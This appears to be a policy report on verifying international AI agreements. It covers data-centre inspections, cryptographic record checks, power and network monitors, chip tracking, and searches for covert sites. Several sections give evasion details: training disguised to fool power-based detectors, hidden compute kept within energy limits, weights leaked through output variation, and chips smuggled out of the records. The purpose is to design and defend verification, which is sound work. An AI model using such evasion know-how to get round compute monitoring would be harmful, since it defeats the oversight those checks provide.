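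New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired on 5 February 2026. It had restricted each side to 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic and never resumed, according to PBS's *Russia says it will stick to New START's nuclear arms limits*. President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in February 2023, citing Western support for Ukraine, but promised to respect the limits.

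Without inspections, it became harder to tell whether Russia was keeping that promise. FAS's *The Aftermath* quotes an American compliance report which found that Russia "may have exceeded the deployed warhead limit by a small number" during parts of 2024. A small excess would not have mattered much by the standard of adequacy, but the loss of confidence that a large one would be detected in time was more serious.

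In September 2025, Putin offered to observe the limits for another year, again without verification. President Trump declined, and his administration has since called for talks that include China, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor* (2026). On 19 November 2026, Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) notes that they set no timetable and announced no arms control talks. Daryl Kimball writes in the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) that the three countries, with Britain and France, have had a formal nuclear dialogue since 2010 without tangible results.

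An AI agreement in 2026 would therefore have no working US-Russian inspection system to copy, and China has never been party to a nuclear arms limitation treaty of this kind. The COVID-19 pandemic interrupted New START's inspections and the war in Ukraine kept them from restarting, but failed inspection methods were not why the treaty ended.

### Where AI falls

Vaynman and Volpe put AI in the dead zone and expect the obstacles to controlling it to be insurmountable. Military and civilian systems will probably look alike from outside, so an inspector would need access to their inner workings. Because so many weapons and products will use AI, that access could also expose a lot of unrelated information. The 2026 paper *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* adds that nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements that experts can check against objective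 standards. No comparable method can yet show in advance that an AI system will cause harm.

Inspectors also cannot count software the way they count missiles, because model weights are easy to copy. The large clusters of chips used for frontier training are easier to count because they are big physical installations. Vaynman and Volpe left microprocessors out of their study because they are components rather than weapons, so their results do not directly cover a limit on chips.

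Still, although AI hardware is easy to see, counting chips does not reveal their purpose, as the example of Horinger showed. A warship has armour and heavy guns that a merchant ship lacks, but civil and military AI can use the same chips. A data centre may also hold the private work of hundreds of companies, so inspectors would have to learn something about what the chips are used for without learning much about the companies using them.

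One way around this is to limit the hardware whatever its purpose. Coe and Vaynman mention that the great powers of the 1920s could have banned all motor vehicles, civilian as well as military, and checked compliance from outside. But they would have lost their cars, lorries and tractors. A cap on all AI chips could also be checked from outside and would also sacrifice civilian uses, though fewer if it covered only the largest clusters. Vaynman and Volpe suggest limiting behaviour instead, such as particular attacks. Other states can observe an attack without inspecting anyone's models, but they can respond only after the damage is done.

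### Lessons for AI, and how far to trust them

Baker is more hopeful than Vaynman and Volpe, largely because he considers only rules on training large models with specialised chips. He concludes that, with preparation, the main difficulties would be no worse than those nuclear inspectors have managed. States disclosed the locations of their nuclear plants, and the superpowers even disclosed their missile bases. Verification need not be prohibitively expensive either, as the IAEA spent only about $150 million on it in 2022.

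Engineers would first have to develop affordable ways to check chips without exposing the owner's secrets. Baker also recommends starting with a limited inspection system that governments can expand later, because every strong nuclear system grew out of a weaker one. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before they accepted them for long-range ones. Starting small and expanding later is less suited to a fast-moving technology. Nuclear inspections took decades to develop, and governments strengthened them most after Iraq nearly succeeded in building a nuclear weapon.

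Wasil and colleagues studied five arrangements covering nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and the export of sensitive technology. They conclude that an AI agreement would need strong verification, technical experts who can update the rules, and benefits for members, such as help with peaceful uses. They expect states to accept more transparency as AI comes to seem more dangerous. In 2021, Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe examined the Baruch Plan for similar lessons. They found that a dangerous new technology can create broad support for radical international control, but that the support may be shallow or cynical. They also thought secrecy was likely to play an important and perhaps harmful part.

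Anyone can find a past treaty to support their conclusion, so the choice of cases matters. Wasil and colleagues chose only arrangements that were established, so their cases cannot show why other attempts failed. Comparing the Biological Weapons Convention with the nuclear inspections suggests that verification matters, but the two also differ in technology, members and penalties. Baker studied the field with the most experience of inspection, which is a sensible way to learn how inspections work but probably overstates how often states accept them.

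Vaynman and Volpe answer part of this objection by examining every technology that met their definition of a weapon, including those on which talks failed. But they had to judge whether each technology was easy or hard to distinguish and whether it had few or many uses, and only five cases fell in the dead zone, too few to show that a treaty on AI is impossible. The before-and-after comparisons are more informative because the rivals stayed the same. American and Soviet negotiators failed to agree on missiles in 1964 and on INF inspections in the early 1980s, then succeeded after the missiles became easier to recognise and the inspections less revealing. But relations between the superpowers also changed in those years, so even these comparisons cannot isolate the effect of verification.

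## Checking what a declared data centre is doing

Inspectors of AI data centres would need a tool as discreet as the missile sensor that American officials proposed in the INF negotiations, and existing AI laws offer no model for one. The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) points out that the Act relies on the developers' own compute figures. The EU, the United States and Britain all lack an independent technical way to check such figures.

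Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that inspectors at a declared site would have to establish that the declared work took place, that it followed the agreed rules, and that the chips did no other large-scale work. "Large-scale" means thousands of AI chips running for several months, so smaller projects would be exempt. An operator who wants to cheat will exploit whatever the inspectors are worst at checking, so one strong method cannot make up for a gap elsewhere.

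The host will want to protect its weights, training data and code, and will also worry that a device fitted by foreign inspectors could spy on it or sabotage its chips. The inspectors will worry that the host's chips and software will give them false readings. American inspectors would have little reason to trust a report from a Huawei chip, and Chinese inspectors might feel the same about Nvidia's. Examining the chips may not be enough to resolve this. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) cites a survey which found that no single technique gives enough assurance that a highly capable adversary has not built something hidden into a chip.

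### One check from declaration to result

Suppose an operator has trained a model on 10,000 chips over 30 days and has to show that it did nothing else with them. A check that combines current proposals would go roughly as follows:

1. The operator declares the run. Its records include the code, the training data, snapshots of the weights and a log of which chips worked on what. They stay on the operator's own computers.
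2. The operator commits to these records by calculating a cryptographic hash of each one. A hash is a short string of characters that works like a fingerprint. Any change to the record changes the hash, but nobody can reconstruct the record from it. The inspectors receive only the hashes, so the operator can't quietly rewrite its records later.
3. Meanwhile, devices on the site's network cables hash the traffic that passes through them. This gives the inspectors evidence that does not depend on the operator's honesty.
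4. The inspectors choose samples at random, such as one hour's work by one group of chips, and the operator has to produce the matching records.
5. A separate cluster of computers checks the records against the hashes. It then starts from one snapshot of the weights, repeats the training and compares the result with the next snapshot. It can also test whether the model obeys the agreed rules.
6. The inspectors learn whether the sample passed, and nothing else leaves the cluster.

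Both sides have to trust the separate cluster. In the version Baker and colleagues describe, the inspectors supply and guard the computers, so they know nobody has tampered with the result. The host controls the room around the computers and monitors everything that leaves, so it knows that a verdict can get out but the host's model weights cannot.

The inspectors then add up the work they have confirmed. Over 30 days, 10,000 chips provide 7.2 million chip-hours. If the confirmed work accounts for 6.9 million, 300,000 are unexplained, which is as much as 417 chips could do in that time. Some of that gap will come from chips breaking down or waiting for data. Verification would still be adequate if a hidden project of that size did not matter.

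Repeating the work exactly is hard because chips round off numbers, and the rounding can differ slightly from one run to the next. If inspectors tolerate small differences, an operator could hide some cheating within them. Cankaya and colleagues report that running a finished model is already exactly repeatable when the hardware, the software and the grouping of requests are the same. In April 2026, DeepSeek published software that makes running a frontier model repeatable, supposedly with little loss of speed. Baker and colleagues also warn that an operator might fabricate records of a training run that never took place, so inspectors would need further tests to recognise a forgery.

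### How many samples inspectors need

Random sampling makes the check practical because the number of samples needed does not depend on the size of the data centre. If a share p of the possible samples would expose undeclared work, n random samples catch at least one instance with a probability of 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is 1 percent, 300 samples give a probability of 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 percent. When p is 0.1 percent, Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 3,200 samples give a 96 percent chance.

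The calculation assumes that the records cover everything the chips did. Inspectors cannot sample work missing from the records, so they also need network logs or power meters. The calculation also assumes that the operator cannot predict the samples when it commits to its records, and that inspectors recognise every false record they draw. If they recognised only half, they would catch the cheat 78 percent of the time with 300 samples, and would need about 600 to get back to 95 percent.

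The samples also have to fall within the period of the violation. Inspectors who spread 300 samples evenly over a year would draw 25 a month. If the operator cheated in only one month, on 1 percent of that month's work, the inspectors would have a 22 percent chance of catching it.

Honest operators can fail a check too. If one honest record in a thousand did not match because of a rounding difference or a damaged file, a check of 300 samples would produce at least one false alarm 26 percent of the time. Inspectors should therefore ask about a single failure before anyone is penalised for it. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors first ask for clarification, then investigate more closely, and demand a pause in the cluster's work only if doubts remain.

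### The six layers

Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification. They think each layer, if fully developed, could verify compliance on its own, and that evading several at once would be much harder.

| Layer | What inspectors could learn from it | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1. On-chip security features** | Which code and data produced a model or an answer | Simple versions are common, but probably not secure enough | A state may be able to defeat them, and a repair can mean replacing the chips |
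| **2. Off-chip network taps** | What data passed between chips or servers | Engineers still have to develop suitable devices and ways to analyse the data | The most thorough taps need redesigned networking hardware |
| **3. Off-chip analog sensors** | Power use and other physical traces of the work | Basic meters exist, but the analysis is experimental | Imprecise, and probably needs a separate cluster to repeat the work |
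| **4. Whistleblower programmes** | What employees choose to report | Could start soon | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| **5. Interviews of personnel** | What employees give away under questioning | Could start soon | Depends on how well people lie |
| **6. National intelligence activities** | Whatever the agencies can find out | In use | Other countries cannot easily check the findings |

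Inspectors could start interviewing employees at a declared site almost immediately, using an agreed list of questions so that employees need not discuss trade secrets. Whistleblowers and intelligence agencies can also expose attempts to defeat the technical layers of verification, because tampering with chips on a large scale takes many people.

### Chips that record their own work

The most detailed record would come from the AI chips. A feature called secure boot makes a chip start only with approved system software. That software could sign a certificate for each piece of work, stating which code and data the chip used and what it produced. Another feature, Confidential Computing, lets two parties run a program they have both approved, without showing each other their data. AISI has used it to run confidential safety tests in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops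 privacy software.

Manufacturers did not design these features to withstand a government that owns the chips and keeps them in its own building. Intel counted 55 flaws in 2024 in security technologies of this kind made by itself and its competitor AMD. Engineers can fix some flaws with new software, but they usually cannot change a chip's circuits after it leaves the factory. Stronger security can also make a chip slower or delay its release, so manufacturers have a commercial reason to do without it.

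Ansari rated 20 hardware mechanisms for governing AI and found that the ones treaties would most need are the least ready. One of these is a meter inside the chip that counts its operations. In one design, thousands of security blocks would each enforce a usage allowance, together taking up less than 1 percent of an H100. Another design puts a guard processor beside the AI chip in a tamper-proof case, which is easier to protect but leaves a single point of failure. The cheapest option is to adapt the performance counters that Nvidia's chips already have. Ansari considers this the weakest against a determined opponent because the counters were built for debugging.

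Ansari thinks a meter that can be broken would still be good enough if tampering left evidence that inspectors could find. The seals and cameras that nuclear inspectors use work this way.

Chips could also be designed to stop working without a licence that the inspectors renew periodically. This would let the inspectors enforce an agreement as well as check compliance, but few governments would let a rival switch off their data centres. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any shutdown. The host could also issue the licences itself while the inspectors watched, so that they would get information but could not withhold a licence.

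### Recording the traffic

With network taps, inspectors do not have to trust the AI chips. The chips in a large training run constantly exchange data, so a tap on every connection between them would reveal a great deal. But manufacturers often package the fastest connections with the chips, and fitting taps there would mean redesigning the hardware.

The design by Cankaya and colleagues taps only the links between the data centre and the outside world. A gateway on these links hashes everything that goes in or out and sends the hashes to the inspectors. It also removes irregularities in the data's timing and labelling that an operator could use to send hidden messages. If the inspectors later pick a hash, the operator must produce the original data and show that declared work explains it.

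The gateway contains no processor that both sides must trust. Passive optical splitters divide the light in the fibre cables, so each side gets its own copy of the signal and can check the other's equipment without being able to interfere. The host can confirm that the inspectors receive only hashes, and the inspectors can confirm that the host has not altered them. When the gateway needs random numbers, each side's device commits to a number before either reveals its own, and the gateway combines the two so that neither side can control the result.

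An operator could still run an undeclared job inside the data centre, but it would have trouble getting the results out. The largest remaining leak is through the model's answers, where small variations can carry information. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that, in the worst case, a cluster of 200,000 chips could leak 40 megabits a second this way, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in under three days. Making the answers exactly repeatable would prevent most of this leakage.

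Cankaya and colleagues designed the gateway with a dishonest operator in mind, but they have not built it or tested it against one. The gateway also works only if no other connection leaves the building, which somebody would have to check physically.

### Telling training from other work

An agreement that limited training but allowed companies to run finished models would require inspectors to tell the two apart. They can try this without seeing any code, because training leaves a different physical trace. In training, after the model produces an answer, working out how to correct its weights takes about twice as much computation as producing the answer did.

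Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, tried to tell training from other work using readings that Nvidia chips already provide, such as power use, temperature and memory use. They recorded nine readings once a second during 1,404 runs on nine types of chip. A classifier trained on these data was 98.2 percent accurate, though it mistook about 3 percent of the other work for training.

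They then acted as both evader and detector for five rounds, each time disguising training in new ways and retraining the classifier on the disguises. Afterwards the classifier caught every disguise it had learned from, but a real operator would invent others. Against types of disguise left out of its training, it was right about 92 percent of the time on average. When the evader had studied the previous version of the classifier, the classifier caught only 43 to 87 percent of the disguised training. It caught at least 99.6 percent when the disguised training ran on several chips at once, which is encouraging because frontier training uses thousands.

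All these results assume that the readings are genuine. Someone who owns the chips and controls the software could report false ones, so the method needs tamper-resistant readings that do not exist yet.

A sensor that belongs to the inspectors avoids this problem. For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cable of one Nvidia H200 and took 10 million readings a second. Using 930 five-second recordings, their classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy, even for AI models it had not been trained on. They also made 680 recordings of training disguised in four ways, and tested the classifier on each disguise after training it on the other three. It detected at least 99 percent of the disguised training for three of the disguises. For the fourth it detected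 48 to 88 percent, which an additional rule raised to at least 98 percent. The disguises reduced the operator's training speed by 28 to 69 percent.

A detector can learn what declared work looks like and flag everything else, without needing examples of forbidden work. Kimpson (2026) tested this in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, using 23.4 hours of recordings from one H200. The detector flagged at least 99.9 percent of the five-second windows that contained training, including training hidden in five different ways. Run as a continuous monitor, it caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared work, typically within three seconds.

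The operator in this experiment was trying to hide training but did not adapt its methods to the detector, so a real opponent might hide it better. The monitor also depends on the original recording of the permitted work. If the recording leaves out a type of permitted work, the monitor will usually raise constant alarms, which the inspectors will notice. But if the operator corrupts the recording, the monitor can miss hidden training with no sign that anything is wrong. Kimpson recommends that inspectors witness the recording and regularly test the monitor with work they know to be forbidden.

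The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours, but the chip was idle for most of that time. The chip served a model for less than half an hour, which is too short to rule out a rate of six false alarms an hour while serving. Even at one every 8.8 hours, a site with a probe on each of its 10,000 chips would get more than 1,000 false alarms an hour, unless the inspectors found a way to combine the readings. Even a correct alarm shows only that the chip did something undeclared, which could be an innocent mistake.

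One meter for a whole site would be much simpler to install. In a large training run, the chips calculate together and then pause to exchange results, so the site's power use rises and falls about once a second. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) adapted a method from sonar to follow this rhythm even when it drifts. The method needs only two meter readings a second. With an honest operator, it detected training in at least 96 percent of five-minute periods.

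The best of the eight disguises tested hid training from the power-based detector in up to 73 percent of the five-minute periods. Over a whole day, however, the detector still caught at least 87 percent of the runs that used this disguise. In small training experiments, the disguise also required 93 to 267 percent more compute for the same result. These results are promising, but the power data came from a computer simulation, and other machinery with a similar rhythm could set off the detector.

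### How much work a power meter can miss

Recognising training is easier than measuring how much computing a chip has done. Every operation takes energy, but an energy meter cannot reliably show whether a chip has done more than its owner declared, because the energy per operation varies with settings that the meter cannot detect. An operator could do its declared work with less energy than expected and use the energy saved for hidden work, and the total energy use would still look plausible.

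Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculate how much hidden work this allows, as a share of what the chip could do if it spent all its time on declared operations:

hidden work ≤ h × (r_high − r_low) / r_hidden + b

Here h is the share of the chip's capacity that the declared work takes up. A declared operation uses between r_low and r_high of energy, and a hidden one uses at least r_hidden. The last term, b, allows for uncertainty about how much power the chip draws when it is not calculating.

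On an Nvidia A100, the measured values of r_high, r_low and r_hidden are 2.19, 1.10 and 0.51 picojoules, and b is about 0.26. The limit on hidden work is therefore 2.14h + 0.26, where h is the share of the chip's time taken up by declared work. The hidden work also has to fit into the remaining time, which limits it to 2(1 − h), because the chip can do the simpler hidden operations twice as fast as the declared ones. The two limits are equal, at 1.16, when declared work takes up 42 percent of the chip's time. In this worst case, the meter cannot rule out 1.16 times as many hidden operations as the number of declared operations the chip could do if it ran nothing else.

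An operator might not be able to reach this limit in practice, since it assumes that all the best conditions for cheating occur at once. Kimpson and colleagues played the operator and hid work equal to 41 percent of the chip's capacity without raising total energy use above what honest work could explain. On a site with 10,000 chips, the same share would equal the capacity of more than 4,000 chips, though nobody has shown that the result for one chip holds for a whole site.

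These results are compatible with the high detection rates in Kimpson's other experiment, because that detector used about 200,000 readings a second to recognise a pattern, while this calculation uses only the total energy.

Repeating samples of the declared work makes the meter much more useful, because the inspectors then know how much energy that work should take. The limit falls from 1.16 to 0.34. If they can also assume that hidden work would resemble the computations of a real language model, it falls to 0.071, and a better estimate of the chip's background power lowers it to 0.059. But all three figures depend on the inspectors knowing how fast the chip was running, which they can't yet reliably find out. Without that information, the limit stays at about 1 even if they repeat the work.

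### More access in place of new technology

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) argue that closer physical access can often substitute for the ideal verification technology, much of which does not exist. Inspectors could visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure no chips are removed. If power readings were too ambiguous, the host could give inspectors temporary access to its code so they could learn what its normal work looks like. The two governments could also rerun samples of the work in a data centre that both considered secure.

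Inspectors could make large training runs impractical instead of trying to detect them. A group of 128 chips, for example, might have fast connections to one another but only slow ones to the rest of the site. The slow connections could carry a model's text answers, but not the much larger weight updates that chips exchange during training. Inspectors would have to check the cables and switches but would not need to see any code. This approach suits sites that only run finished models, since a site with permission to train would need its fast connections. Scher and Thiergart expect that agreements may later have to cover inference and the later stages of training as well.

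Access can replace technology only as far as the host will tolerate it. In Coe and Vaynman's model, inspections that revealed too much ruled out a deal even if they detected every violation. Scher and Thiergart assume that governments are worried enough about AI to accept a lot of intrusion. Baker and colleagues emphasise devices that reveal little, which would suit less worried governments but will take longer to develop. Both approaches include a trusted cluster for rerunning samples of the computation, and Scher and Thiergart also want work on the devices to start early.

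### What is ready and what would take years

Governments that wanted to start checking data centres at the end of 2026 could use site visits, chip counts, cameras, interviews and ordinary power meters. They could also require operators to hash their records, which is a standard technique. These measures would make a large violation riskier, but they would not reliably reveal what each chip was doing.

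| Measure | State at the end of 2026 | Published estimate |
|---|---|---|
| **Visits, chip counts and cameras** | Ready | Could start immediately (Scher and Thiergart) |
| **Gateway for outside traffic** | A design without a hardware test | A small team of engineers for a few months to build a demonstration (Cankaya and colleagues) |
| **Guard processor added to existing chips** | Needs development | Under two years to design and test one version (Scher and Thiergart) |
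| **Tap or sensor for every chip** | Needs development | Millions of devices, or far fewer with larger errors (Baker and colleagues) |
| **On-chip meter** | Needs research | 18 months to 4 years to develop, then 4 more to spread (Ansari) |
| **Replacement of insecure chips** | Depends on better chips | About $120 billion for 4 million chips (Baker and colleagues) |

The estimate for a guard processor dates from November 2024, and in April 2026 Ansari still counted that design among those needing research. The gateway estimate covers only a demonstration. Specialists would then have to attack it before either government could rely on it.

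The most useful next step for power sensors would be to test them on a real cluster with many chips, against a separate team that knows how the detector works and has time to adapt. The published experiments used single chips, small groups of chips or simulations, and in all of them the researchers themselves chose how to disguise the workloads.

If work began now, on-chip meters would be widespread between mid-2032 and the end of 2034, by Ansari's figures. Ansari warns that the opportunity may last only about that long, because such a plan is practical only while a few companies make nearly all the advanced chips.

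## Finding hidden chips, data centres and research

Even a perfect meter on every chip at a declared site would reveal nothing about a secret site. Tighter checks on declared sites also give a party that wants to cheat more reason to build a secret one. Secret facilities were the weak point of nuclear inspections too. An agreement on AI would therefore also need some assurance that the parties have declared nearly all the chips that matter.

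### How large a covert project has to be

Whether a state can hide a training run depends mostly on the run's size. Suppose each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40 percent of an H100's peak speed, and draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling. In 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, one chip does about 3.5 × 10²¹ FLOP. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs about 29,000 chips and 40 megawatts, while a run of 10²⁴ FLOP needs only about 290 chips and 0.4 megawatts.

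Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compare eight proposals for international AI agreements or for ways to verify them. Four of the eight name a size above which they would ban training, and the four differ by a factor of a thousand:

| Largest run allowed | Proposals with this limit | Chips to reach it in 100 days | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| **10²⁷ FLOP** | Two | 290,000 | 400 megawatts |
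| **10²⁶ FLOP** | None | 29,000 | 40 megawatts |
| **10²⁵ FLOP** | One | 2,900 | 4 megawatts |
| **10²⁴ FLOP** | One | 290 | 0.4 megawatts |

Anyone breaking the highest limit would have to hide one of the largest data centres in the world, while breaking the lowest, which comes from a draft agreement by MIRI, would mean hiding a few rooms of computers. A low limit rules out more of the dangerous models but is much harder to enforce.

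A patient state could also spread the run of 10²⁶ FLOP over two years, which would need only about 4,000 chips and 5.5 megawatts. Today that would be pointless, because a project started later with better chips and methods would finish first. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) uses a rule of thumb that the longest run worth starting, in years, is 1 divided by the combined annual growth rate of hardware value, algorithmic efficiency and spending. At present rates this is about four and a half months. Under an agreement that slowed all three, it would be about two years, which would make slow, small, hidden projects more worthwhile.

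### Following chips from the factory

The most dependable way to prevent covert sites is to keep chips from reaching them. According to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), TSMC makes about 90 percent of the most advanced AI chips. Only three firms make the high-bandwidth memory these chips need, and only ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing their circuits. Inspectors could record each chip at the factory and follow it through testing and packaging to a monitored data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten think this would work at almost any threshold, because a secret factory for frontier chips is not feasible today and governments could halt production as a last resort.

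Chips that companies have already sold are a bigger problem. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Working from this data, Koopmanschap and Barten expect further work to trace much of the remainder and leave around a million chips unaccounted for. A million chips could do almost 35 runs of 10²⁶ FLOP at once. That number of chips is a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster, not an estimate of its size, since many of them probably belong to small, ordinary businesses.

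Even when a chip's owner is known, its location may not be. Epoch AI has located only 15 percent of the chips, although it looked only for large facilities. The totals can also be wrong by as much computing power as inspectors might be looking for. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records that an error corrected in April 2026 had inflated the holdings of unnamed owners by about 1 million H100-equivalents, or 5 percent of the world total.

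Smuggling is the best-studied way chips drop out of the records. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's AI compute. The 90 percent range for the smuggled total is 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch AI used two methods. The first added up the cases in indictments and news reports, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, then adjusted for false allegations and undetected smuggling to give a median of about 530,000. The second multiplied the number of dealers in China by the amount each one sells, which gave a median of about 700,000.

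The biggest unknown is what share of smuggling is discovered. Epoch AI assumes about a quarter, with a range of 10 to 80 percent, and chose the figure partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, had earlier estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, close to Epoch AI's estimate of 169,000. The two estimates are not independent, because Epoch AI based its dealer calculation on the CNAS model.

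Trade records offer a separate check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with large-scale smuggling.

Beijing may know about smuggled chips that are hidden from Washington. Many seem to have gone to ordinary buyers, including a Chinese appliance company that placed an order worth $120 million. If China joined an agreement, it could declare these chips, but American officials could not tell a full declaration from a partial one. For example, if China declared 600,000 smuggled H100-equivalents and left out another 100,000, both the declared total and the true one would fall well within Epoch AI's estimated range.

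The AI Futures Project estimates that China could obtain between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI compute without leaving unambiguous evidence, if it began diverting chips a year before a deal and the United States carried out its side competently. The estimate is quoted in a reader's comment on the group's *Additional research for Plan A*. At the end of 2025, that share of the world's stock would have been about 22,000 to 310,000 H100-equivalents. The low figure is not quite enough for a 100-day run of 10²⁶ FLOP, and the high one is enough for ten such runs at once. The project's members had different intuitions about this and remain very uncertain.

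### Looking for sites from above

A large data centre is easy to recognise by its cooling equipment. One with 10,000 H100s gives off about 10 megawatts of heat and fits into a building of some 2,000 square metres. It needs large cooling towers or chillers, which are rare on buildings that small. In one open study that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, a program for recognising data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. Four sites are a small sample, and intelligence agencies may do better, but smaller sites are also physically less distinctive. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 fits into a shipping container.

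At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, 10 megawatts is enough for about 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, slightly more than GPT-4 took. Inspectors might therefore be able to verify a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP on training runs of ordinary length with satellites alone, but not a limit of 10²⁴. This assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. If someone is, Koopmanschap and Barten think inspectors could not rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, although the larger ones would be difficult to hide.

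*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) finds that thermal satellites would probably miss a working data centre on the seabed, because the sea disperses its heat. It would be easier to detect during construction, since few shipyards can make the pressure vessels and only about 60 ships can lay submarine cables. The hardware also needs frequent manual repairs during large training runs, so ships would have to keep returning to the site. Teague and colleagues think anyone cheating on a treaty would more likely choose underground sites or disguised industrial buildings.

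Paperwork can help with both. Data centres need many specialised parts besides chips, so Baker and colleagues suggest examining suppliers' records. They also suggest copying nuclear inspectors, who visit facilities during construction to check that the builders have not added hidden rooms.

### Searching the power grid

Parshall asks whether utilities could find much smaller sites, down to 16 H100s, the largest cluster that MIRI's draft would leave unregistered. Such a site draws about 26 kilowatts day and night, as much as 20 American households. Most businesses use far less power at night, so a small AI site with its own meter would stand out. A utility in British Columbia did something similar when illegal cannabis growers were stealing electricity at up to about 4,000 sites of roughly this size, by Parshall's estimate. It compared the power entering each part of its network with the power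 its customers' meters recorded, and cut the theft by more than 80 percent.

A small site that shares a meter with a much larger business is harder to find. Developers can divide a training run among many such sites, each of which trains its own copy of the model and periodically exchanges updates with the others. Parshall estimates that 235,000 American sites use enough power to mask 16 H100s, and proposes inspecting a random selection. If k of N possible sites are covert and inspectors visit n of the N at random, the chance of finding at least one covert site is about 1 − (1 − n/N)ᵏ. The table shows how many visits a year would give a 95 percent chance of finding one within two years.

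| Covert run, spread over two years | Sites with 16 chips each | Inspections a year |
|---|---|---|
| **10²⁵ FLOP** | 13 | 24,000 |
| **10²⁶ FLOP** | 131 | 2,600 |
| **10²⁷ FLOP** | 1,313 | 270 |

Finding a smaller run takes more inspections because fewer sites are involved. The number needed would double if inspectors recognised only half of the covert sites they visited. In the worst case for inspectors, where the operator hides small clusters within much larger businesses, Parshall estimates that they would need about 6,700 inspections a year for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP and 40,000 for one of 10²⁵. For comparison, the American workplace safety agency carries out about 30,000 inspections a year.

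These figures apply to a government searching its own territory with meters it trusts. An American inspector would need China's permission to read Chinese meters, and would have to consider whether someone had altered the readings. Parshall also leaves out sites that generate their own power. Scher and Thiergart point out that the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to a few hundred megawatts, while 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts. The grid method is therefore better suited to a government enforcing a limit on its own companies than to catching a rival government.

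### People who know about a secret project

The best evidence against another government may come from people. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, expects whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to be the most effective means of detecting covert projects. A project has to recruit researchers, buy equipment and pay for both, and any of these may leave traces. Dividing it among many small sites makes each site less conspicuous but means that more people know about the project. The run with 131 sites would involve the owners of 131 businesses, as well as electricians and at least one or two full-time repair technicians.

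Scher suggests rewarding informants as the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) does. The SEC pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Money might matter less than safety to someone inside a state's secret programme, so Scher also proposes asylum for whistleblowers and their families. Inspectors could interview researchers with an official from each researcher's own country in the room. Lie detectors are too unreliable to be conclusive, but a suspicious result could prompt further investigation.

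Defectors first reported on the Soviet biological weapons programme 17 years after the Biological Weapons Convention was signed. Evidence that late would be useless for AI, which is a reason not to rely on informants. But nobody offered Soviet scientists rewards or interviewed them under the treaty, so a system built to encourage informants might work faster.

Intelligence agencies would look for covert projects whether or not an agreement mentioned them, but the agreement could make their work easier. For example, American and Soviet treaties from the early 1970s onwards forbade each side to interfere with the satellites and other technical means the other used for verification. Scher expects AI research to be harder to find than weapons programmes were, because chips and data centres are its only conspicuous physical ingredients.

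### What the eight proposals leave out

Koopmanschap and Barten sort the measures in the eight proposals by purpose. Some stop the owners of monitored chips from breaking the rules, some keep new chips from going to unmonitored places, and some find chips that are already hidden. The proposals concentrate on monitored chips. Two of the eight contain no measure for finding hidden chips. One of these two would ban runs above 10²⁵ FLOP, but a site too small for satellites to recognise could exceed that limit. None of the proposals examines how well its measures would work as the necessary sites got smaller.

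The usual answer to gaps in detection is to combine several methods. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) compares this to stacking slices of Swiss cheese so that each covers the holes in the others. This works only if the methods have different gaps. A smaller site uses less power, needs less cooling and employs fewer people, so most of the methods become less effective at the same time. Combining them could make 29,000 chips very difficult to hide and still leave 290 fairly safe from detection.

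Hidden chips would be less of a problem if governments started tracking new chips early. Inspectors would then only have to find chips that existed when the agreement began, and those would gradually wear out. Koopmanschap and Barten do not consider how the United States and China would check each other's tracking.

### Checking research itself

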